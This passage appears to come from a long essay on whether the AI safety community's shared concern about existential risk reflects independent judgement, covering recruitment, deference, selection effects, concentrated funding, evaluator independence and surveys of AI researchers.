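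Direct evidence that votes change what members believe is hard to find. The closest comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field, in February 2026. Attendees wrote memos for one another beforehand, and the organisers highlighted some and then ranked the memos by attendees' votes. Memos about risks from AI that obeys its operators, such as a small group using it to seize permanent power, did very well. In a survey for the event, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more resources to address the danger of people using AI to seize power.

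One critic called the sequence an echo chamber in which the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, ask them to read memos by the most central figures, poll them, and then announce that leaders agree. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos, and that earlier disagreements about priorities had helped prompt the survey. Neither account can be ruled out without a record of when each person read the memos and answered the survey.

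Forum users also describe the danger in more than one way. *From paperclips to bombs* analysed 884 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, and found two coexisting framings of AI risk.

### Courses, career advice and fellowships

According to the 2023 warning to organisers, participants in an introductory reading group can skim the texts, follow the discussion leader, and leave believing the conclusion without being able to reconstruct the argument. Some leaders know little about machine learning, and may quote the share of researchers who give AI some chance of causing catastrophe without adding that experts differ widely. The warning cites Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, who had remarked that few people could give him an argument for working on existential risk from AI that he didn't find obviously flawed.

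If twenty students finish such a course in agreement, their agreement may only reflect the judgement of whoever chose the readings. The warning included proposals that groups read the texts during the meeting, invite disagreement, check whether participants can argue both sides, and stop using conversations to persuade. It also included reasons to think the problem was overstated, for example that people might do useful work without understanding the whole case and that alignment researchers already disagree about a lot. Because the warning is based on experience rather than a count, it shows that insiders saw the danger but not how often it occurred.

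80,000 Hours, the main career advice service in effective altruism, ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that address them. The ranking gives thousands of readers the same answer about what matters most. The advice also makes it harder for people to change their minds, since someone who has moved city and given up another career for AI safety has a lot to lose by deciding that the risk is small. Ahmed argues that AI safety is no longer neglected, because it now receives so much money.

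Fellowships select people as well as teach them. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is nearly as competitive as Harvard's, according to Transformer. Mentors can therefore choose able applicants who share their interests. A mentor's trainees may then share her methods and blind spots, even if each thinks carefully. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field, have complained that the many new fellows studying the inner workings of language models keep rediscovering methods the field already had. The courses, the advice service and the fellowships also share a funder, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of the funder's staff.

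People inside the field have also criticised the logic of recruitment. *Now what* describes a "pyramid scheme argument", in which a newcomer reasons that she can double her impact by bringing in two people like herself. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would be left to do the research. An equally important problem is that recruits who resemble the recruiter are likely to make her mistakes.

### Deference to a few people

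Four of McLean's 17 interviewees thought that many members do not think for themselves enough. They named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano among the few whose views others adopt, and Turner spoke of "hero worship". Another interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected there were many "people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". If he is right, asking members whether they defer won't reveal how many do.

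Deference removes independence more directly than a shared book does, because a follower would have said something else if the leader had. It can still be reasonable. Coady argued that when people choose their authorities well, their agreement adds some support to the authority's view, and a newcomer who trusts Christiano on a technical matter may be choosing well. The interviews don't show how carefully members choose, because they contain only four people's impressions of their colleagues.

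Members have also complained that some numbers gain authority as people repeat them. One called it a vice of effective altruism to put invented figures into a simple model and present the alarming output as a forecast. Their example was the model behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that 80,000 Hours covered in the first video on a new channel. The modellers had defended their work by arguing that a bad model is better than none. The forecast might still come true, but a large audience for the video doesn't mean that many people have checked the model.

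### Who never joins, and who leaves

A community can become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 900 students take an introductory course and each independently estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe. A third of them say 1%, a third say 5% and a third say 30%, for an average of 12%. More worried students are more likely to join the field, so perhaps 10 of those who said 1% join, along with 30 of those who said 5% and 100 of those who said 30%. The 140 who join have an average estimate of about 23%, nearly double the class average.

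Each member in this example worked out her view alone. A poll of the field would still give a distorted result, because it would not reach the 760 people who did not join.

Selection of this kind almost certainly happens, though no one has measured how much. McLean acknowledged that everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. One reader of the summit survey pointed out that people who expect human-level AI to be far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that those who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists. Outsiders also stay away for other reasons. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the community as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development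 whom McLean interviewed, suspected that some members were happy with this and preferred to work only with people who shared their views.

Members also resemble one another in age and education. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that effective altruists are mostly white men aged 25 to 34, that more than 90% have a degree, and that a fifth attend one of the world's top 20 universities. Not everyone in AI safety is an effective altruist, so these figures describe the AI safety community only loosely. One interviewee said that the main advocates of the movement's causes were all self-taught, with no professional background in them, but had largely made up for it.

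When people leave the community, the effect is the same as if they had never joined. Émile Torres spent ten years in these circles, working largely on AI safety, and is now among the community's harshest critics, but a survey of current members would no longer include Torres's opinion.

### How much do members disagree?

McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, even though all these pressures ought to produce a group that thinks alike. The table shows how his 17 interviewees divided on some of the main questions. Those not counted on a question either did not address it or took no clear side.

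| Question | One view | Opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI be much like today's language models? | 7 say roughly yes | 4 say roughly no |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 think it likely | 1 thinks it unlikely |
| Is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals a credible route to disaster? | 7 accept it to some degree | 2 reject it |
| Should safety advocates press for regulation? | 7 stress its value | 2 are unenthusiastic |
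| Is reverse-engineering neural networks among the best research bets? | 6 say yes | 2 say no |

The doubters had thought through their positions. Turner argued that language models are good at grasping what people mean, which undermines the old idea that a machine would take every request literally. He thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose, another researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme and permanent inequality at about 5%.

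McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, which must explain some of the disagreement he found. His sample included no one from Yudkowsky's institute, one of the most alarmed groups in the field, because its staff were unavailable. He did the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, and opinions may have shifted since.

The more recent summit survey asked for the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

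Part of that gap may come from the wording. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of "disempowerment", which might not be a bad outcome in itself. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Miller's calibration condition fails here, because respondents who gave the same number may not have agreed on what outcome they were estimating.

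They also differed over priorities. Those who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of AI taking over by itself, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. The memos showed disputes over whether current models are already misaligned and whether handing safety research to AI is a real plan or only a hope. Critics of the survey said it still missed much of the field. One listed five schools of thought within AI safety, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, and an attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

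Members share a framing in the sense that they agree much more about the question than about the answers, on which they disagree a great deal. Engineers can similarly argue for years over whether a crack is one metre deep or five without asking whether it is the main danger to the valley. Every respondent at the summit put the risk at 5% or more. Someone who thought it was one in a million would have had little reason to attend.

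The range from 5% to 95% is good evidence that members don't simply recite a number, but it doesn't show whether the whole group is too worried or not worried enough. If all 59 estimates were five percentage points too high, the spread would be the same.

### The same habits among the critics

AI ethics researchers, who focus on present harms, have their own framing. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, the computer scientist Gebru (2022) described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement that had come to drive the research agenda in AI. Gebru and Torres later named their target TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are overlapping beliefs about remaking humanity and its distant future through technology.

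Torres told Hendrix that these ideas, as well as profit, explain why the leading AI companies exist. The founders' histories give this some support. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, for instance, moved in these circles before they founded DeepMind. Torres also claims that almost nobody would be discussing human-level AI today without the ideologies, which is much harder to test. Wiener's 1960 warning suggests that some version of the worry would have arisen anyway. And the origin of a belief does not show that it is false.

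The acronym affects its users much as "p(doom)" does. It groups seven bodies of thought into one movement, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted that the seven belong together. Jacob Metcalf, another guest on the podcast, used it throughout as a label for a single group with money and a plan.

The critics also created their own venue. Metcalf and Jenna Burrell edited First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue that included the TESCREAL paper and the study by Ahmed and colleagues. Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf called the process "supportive", explaining that reviewers elsewhere had discouraged the contributors from writing about power or being too negative about the field. AI safety researchers similarly say they prefer their own forums because established venues are slow or unwelcoming.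 In both cases, most of the people who check the work already share the writers' concerns.

*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with people who work in technology, found that within AI ethics, approaches relying on automation and numbers had gained some legitimacy, while those that start from people's lived experience had not. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also collaborate mostly within their own communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that 83.1% of links between co-authors are within one community. The figure would be about half if the communities were equal in size and people paired up at random.

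The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a third framing, "AI as Normal Technology", which is also the new name of their newsletter, formerly *AI Snake Oil*. They see AI as a powerful tool whose effects, like those of electricity, depend on how people and institutions gradually adopt it, so they think researchers should ask how to make society resilient, not how to control a superintelligence. Both names give a conclusion before the argument begins, and a newsletter's readers are self-selected, just as a forum's are.

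One argument shows how claims circulate among critics. Ahmed told Overthink that instructions for making bioweapons have been on the internet since it began, and credited the point to Narayanan, Kapoor and her mentor, Safiya Noble. She made the same point to Hendrix without naming anyone. Someone who heard both interviews might count four experts who dismiss the danger, but none of them is a biologist. The argument also does not address whether a chatbot could help a novice carry out the instructions.

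People in one camp sometimes find the other's arguments convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. One writer who fears such risks, and strongly disagrees with them about AI, recalled being far more sympathetic to this argument than most people with the same fears. The writer worried that if governments relaxed their demand for scientific evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules. Support from someone who rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's overall view is better evidence for this argument than agreement from one of their regular readers.

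## Does shared funding explain the agreement?

Many of the courses, fellowships and research groups that pass on the community's framing rely on funding from the same foundation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics suspect that people in AI safety agree because the same donors pay them.

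### How concentrated is the money?

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the community, published a map of about $2.88 billion in AI safety funding. Roughly 71% of it came from Coefficient, which makes the field's funding more concentrated than if two funders each supplied half, even if many small donors supply the rest.

Weiss-Blatt's total almost certainly includes funding for 2026, so not all of it has been spent. Coefficient's 71% comes to about $2.04 billion. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Without 2026, those commitments add up to only $519 million, and the remaining $1.5 billion would equal nine more years of giving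 at the 2024 rate. As much as half of Coefficient's share may therefore be forecasts and recent promises. However, Coefficient's figures may not include its grants for AI policy, which could explain part of the gap.

Even a firm commitment can take years to pay out. Coefficient announced $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, whose *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total. Counting the announced amount instead of the amount received therefore triples the figure for this grant.

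Some published totals are far higher. The New York Post reported that, by the Bull Moose Project's count, a network of donors around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's account deceptive. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011 at $7 billion, and the foundation is a major funder of global health and animal welfare. The $5.9 billion therefore probably includes a lot of money for causes unrelated to AI.

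A count of donations to safety groups also leaves out money from AI companies and opponents of regulation. The best-known such opponent is Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gives its spending, and Fortune (2026) reported a pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

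| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, AI safety, 2025 | $351 million | committed |
| Coefficient, AI safety, 2026 | over $1 billion | forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes, one year from March 2026 | $1 billion | pledged |
| Leading the Future, at launch | over $100 million | announced |
| Leading the Future, to mid-October 2026 | $28.4 million | spent |

Pledges inflate the opponents' total too. Leading the Future and its affiliates had just over $20 million left in October. That amount plus what they had spent comes to only about half of the sum announced. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after his staff objected.

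Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, about twelve times what Leading the Future had spent on elections in total. But research grants and campaign advertisements serve different purposes, and AI companies have far more money than either organization. Coefficient's money matters because it provides most of this small field's funding.

Some of that money comes from other donors. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. But extra donors add little independence if the same staff choose the grants. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute drawing top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after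 their first conversation. Requiring so few approvals speeds up grants, which is useful if powerful AI is close, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

### How a field of honest people can become biased

Funding can change what people say. A researcher who comes to doubt the danger from AI may keep quiet to protect her salary. Funding can also enlarge the group that already holds an opinion, without changing anyone's mind, by paying its members to hire, teach and publish.

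The history of AI safety fits the second description better. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger years before Moskovitz and Tuna launched what became Coefficient. Moskovitz and Tuna's money can't have produced the original arguments, but it has affected how many people now make them. An individual's involvement can also come before the money. Goertzel (2026) writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, belonged to the community before he worked for any AI company.

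*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows that selection can mislead a whole field even when nobody lies. Its example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors believed this would prevent heart attacks. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown warned that the drugs could make the problem worse, and his group tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle instead measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

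Drug companies hired the researchers who used the quick method. The companies arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should judge the drugs, and they cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects. The quick method became standard, even among researchers who took no company money. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had recommended the same method before the companies hired him, and some company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

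A reader might still suspect that the money swayed these researchers without their noticing. Holman and Bruner ruled this out by simulating a field in which it cannot happen:

1. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug, which works 45% of the time, and withholding it, which works 50% of the time. They don't know these rates.
2. Each researcher has her own method of judging success, which can make either option look better or worse than it is.
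3. In each round, everyone tests the option she currently thinks better. She then revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
4. Occasionally someone leaves. Her replacement adopts the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials.
5. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin. The payment does not alter her method or her beliefs.

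The fourth and fifth steps together cause the damage. Suppose one researcher leaves, each of the remaining 19 runs 75 trials a round, and five of them use methods biased toward the drug. The newcomer has a 26% chance of learning such a method. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the five, the chance rises to 45%. A newcomer who learns one may then qualify for company money herself, making the next newcomer even more likely to learn a biased method.

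In the simulations, company funding made the field less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered the chance further. Company funding had no such effect when everyone used the same unbiased method, because the company had nobody to favour.

Holman and Bruner found that adding a public funder did not necessarily help. When the funder supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round, the field became less reliable. A researcher who could run 60 trials alone would reach 80 with 20 paid for by the company, and so win a public grant as well, while an equally able colleague without company money would get no grant. The field did much better when the public funder ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants.

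The model requires only that a funder prefer some methods to others, so it could apply to Coefficient even though Coefficient isn't selling a drug. The head of its AI safety grantmaking thinks AI may transform the world within a few years, and writes that people who took this prospect seriously look "increasingly correct". One of the foundation's teams plans specifically for that case, although others also plan for slower progress. A researcher whose methods point to slow progress may well find it harder to get a large grant. Other donors who judge applicants by their track records will tend to choose people Coefficient has already helped, so their decisions are not necessarily independent of Coefficient's.

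If Coefficient has chosen the better methods, the same process will spread them, and the field will reach the truth sooner. The model explains how a funder's judgement can become a field's consensus, but it provides no evidence about whether that judgement is good. In cardiology, a trial that counted deaths eventually resolved the question. Nobody can run an equivalent trial for human extinction, so a mistaken consensus about it could last much longer.

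### Are the evaluators independent?

Independence matters most for the organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, because the public relies on them to check companies' claims. Twelve of them form the AI Evaluator Forum, which wants AI companies to let "meaningfully independent" evaluators work inside them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that most of the twelve don't fit that description. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies paid for "Cleaner Futures" to inspect those companies.

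In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he turned to the Forum's written standard. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the company at the same time, but does not ask about recent jobs or pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant. He found real cases that the checklist had missed:

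- One evaluator on a team assessing Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for the evaluator METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI.

METR had published the job talks itself, so disclosure worked in that case even though the checklist failed. Neither case shows that a tie changed a finding, but Bak-Coleman's argument doesn't require that, because he is asking whether the public has good reason to trust the results.

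METR states that it has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But the companies give it free use of their models, and its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that several allow research use even when METR isn't evaluating their models. This access could matter more than a grant, since an evaluator that loses it has little to evaluate.

These statements contradict the harshest version of the charge. The critic Kevin Bass (2026) wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", arguing that Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares and funds most of the community. METR's published donor list includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient, but it does include pooled funds such as Longview's and ends with "many others", so an indirect link is still possible.

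METR's social ties are harder to dismiss. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people she had lived with or dated.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, a definition that does not cover friendship. Anthropic has given METR access much like an employee's, and has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture takes Anthropic's money but comes from outside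 the AI safety community, whereas METR comes from inside the community but does not take Anthropic's money. If both found the same fault in a model, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between two evaluators with the same ties.

### From funding to falsehood

Some critics go further and treat the money as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited an earlier Weiss-Blatt count of more than $1 billion as evidence that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear brings the safety groups more power. Parts of this loop exist. For example, Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*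 (2026) reports that a nonprofit close to the movement is spending that sum on AI journalism. But such a loop could form just as easily if the danger were real.

The newspaper reader in the earlier example thought there was a 1% chance that the dam was cracked, and raised it to 91% after ten independent engineers reported a crack. Suppose she learns that a donor searched the country for ten engineers who would say this, and could have found them whether or not the dam was cracked. Their reports are then no evidence about the dam either way, so she should go back to 1%, but has no reason to go lower. If one of the engineers hands her a photograph of the crack, she should judge it on its merits, regardless of who paid for it.

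If Moskovitz's money discredited the case for regulation, as Sacks reasons, then the money behind Leading the Future would also discredit the case against it. The group's founding donors included AI investors and the president of OpenAI, all of whom could lose money from strict rules.

Evidence of shared funding can justify giving less weight to the number of people who agree. Miller's diversity condition requires that they have different sources of money, and a field with one dominant funder falls well short of that. But the leaders who answered the summit survey disagreed widely about the size of the risk, so the funding doesn't dictate an answer. It is more likely to have affected who was there to take the survey.

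If concern about AI faded after a sudden loss of safety funding, that would not necessarily show that the money had sustained it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that major safety donors are heavily exposed. A commenter on Chen's questions pointed out that such a crash would probably also mean that self-improving AI was less imminent, which is a good reason to worry less.

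### Too close to the companies to oppose them?

Other critics point to the same ties but accuse the community of being too gentle. Williams makes this complaint about effective altruists and adds that they are too open to handing the future to AI. Bass puts Good Ventures' Anthropic shares at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and concludes that the community has too much money at stake to stop spreading alarm. The shares could equally make the community reluctant to see Anthropic shut down.

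The two charges are compatible. People with an interest both in alarm and in the companies' success might warn loudly of disaster and then recommend inspectors instead of a halt. But people with no such interest might do the same if they think that a halt is impossible, or that less careful developers would take over. The conflict of interest is therefore a reason to be cautious about the community's advice on whether to slow down, but it has less bearing on whether severe risks deserve research.

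Company employees don't always fund the same causes as their employers' leaders. Hashim and Irwin report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund the political groups opposing Leading the Future, which Brockman had backed. However, Anthropic itself backs one of the main safety groups.

Semafor quotes an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for giving it away. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But the more the community relies on this new money, the more its budget will depend on the share prices of the companies it wants to restrain. The Next Web points out that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just when the case for checking them was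 getting stronger.

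## How far do AI researchers outside the community agree?

AI researchers far outnumber the AI safety community. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) counted 165,226 authors behind one collection of AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. If most of these people share the safety community's view of the danger, that community's forums, fellowships and donors can explain only a small part of the agreement.

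Two survey results seem to conflict. In January 2024, news outlets reported in headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But when O'Donovan's team asked researchers what most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk.

### Four surveys

The 5% comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and 2,778 people took part. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ*, written after a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, still listed the newer results as "coming soon".

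The 3% figure comes from a survey by O'Donovan's team at University College London. In June 2024, the team emailed 99,516 of the authors it had found, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 replies.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) ran a much smaller survey to find out which beliefs lie behind worry and scepticism about existential risk. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The rest were doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the work.

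The newest figures come from a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a plan to track what experts and the public believe about AI through monthly surveys. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the May and June 2026 survey wave.

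| Survey | Who answered | Response | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues, paid $50 | 15% | Probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, unpaid | 4–8%, depending on the count | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk |
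| Field, 2025 | 111 researchers, engineers and students | 10% | Should technical AI researchers "be concerned about catastrophic risks"? | 77% agree |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Standing panel of experts from several fields | Invited panel | Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

### A probability is not a priority

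Suppose a pollster asks people living below a dam what worries them most about the valley. Most mention rents or the local school, and three in a hundred mention the dam. The pollster then asks the same people how likely the dam is to burst, and their median answer is 5%. These answers are consistent, because a person can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about something else.

In the UCL survey, for example, the use of people's data without consent came in the top three when researchers picked possible harms from a list. When the same researchers had to name one worry in their own words, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data. There is a similar gap between surveys on misinformation, which was the main worry of 8.8% of the UCL respondents, while 86% of those whom Grace and colleagues asked said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

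Respondents could give only one answer, so no single worry drew a large share. The most common, malicious use, reached 10.6%. The totals also depend on how the researchers grouped the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues combined four kinds of misuse and overuse to reach nearly 25%, but they highlighted existential risk alone. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI, 1.6% unspecified safety fears and 1.0% human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. A total of 12% would still be a small minority, but more than three times the share for existential risk alone.

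Karanam, one of the UCL team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". The survey shows that few researchers put existential risk first, but it didn't ask whether they were concerned about it. Karanam concedes later in the piece that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

The AI Impacts survey supports a similar conclusion about priorities. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want, and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. And 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

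Many researchers who are optimistic about AI also think it could lead to disaster. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. O'Donovan's team also describes a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

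### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its extinction question. Those asked about AI advances in general gave a median probability of 5%, while those asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because an inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment.

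Forecasts of dates were even less consistent. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues report the gap and cite such effects as a reason not to take any one answer as an accurate guide.

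The most extreme case is a 2023 study of the general public, described in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025). The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. Among people asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and shown examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

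AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million, but felt obliged to write a whole number, would have written 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as rounding up from a tiny number. This answers the worry about rounding well, but it is weaker evidence that researchers have a settled figure in mind. The 5% is best read as "too likely to ignore", and the difference between 5% and 10% probably means very little.

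The question also combines extinction with "severe disempowerment". Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, so headlines about wiping out humanity overstated the answers. The threshold for a catastrophe matters just as much. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. A journalist could truthfully report that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not, or that they put the chance of a catastrophe this century as low as 2%.

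Some researchers object to the premises of AI Impacts' survey questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that many of the questions took an "existential-risk perspective". Some, including one about good and bad outcomes, did tell respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, but the three extinction questions did not, and their medians were no lower. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. When AI Impacts did name a rough mechanism, the loss of human control, the median was higher.

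Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and this objection is harder to answer. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but she argues that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that even unreliable guesses are enough to disprove this.

The people who run a survey can also misread its wording. Members of the forecasting panel had to predict how the panel would judge which of three scenarios best matched AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* summarised the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. On the same forum, titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that predicting a panel's verdict is different from giving a probability. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of rapid progress may still expect hardly anyone to choose that scenario. The Institute revised its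 report.

### The people who did not answer

Dietterich received AI Impacts' invitation, read the questions and declined. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried researchers are.

In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. By a rough calculation, if researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be just under half, and the true median would be below 5%. Response rates can differ that much, since women responded at only about two-thirds of the average rate. But the true share would be as low as one in ten only if researchers with that view were more than twelve times as likely to respond. The finding that many researchers take the possibility seriously is therefore fairly secure, even though the exact median is not.

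AI Impacts has some evidence that the bias is small. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few sceptics can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought, and so had little reason to take part out of alarm, also gave a median answer of 5%. Sceptics such as Dietterich may still have stayed away. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had not taken the 2024 survey, two of the twelve who replied said they wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from such research.

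The UCL survey had a lower response rate than the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%, because they count different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% ended up in the analysis. On the AI Impacts survey, 15% started and 14% finished. The UCL team acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to answer them, and this could have moved the 3% in either direction.

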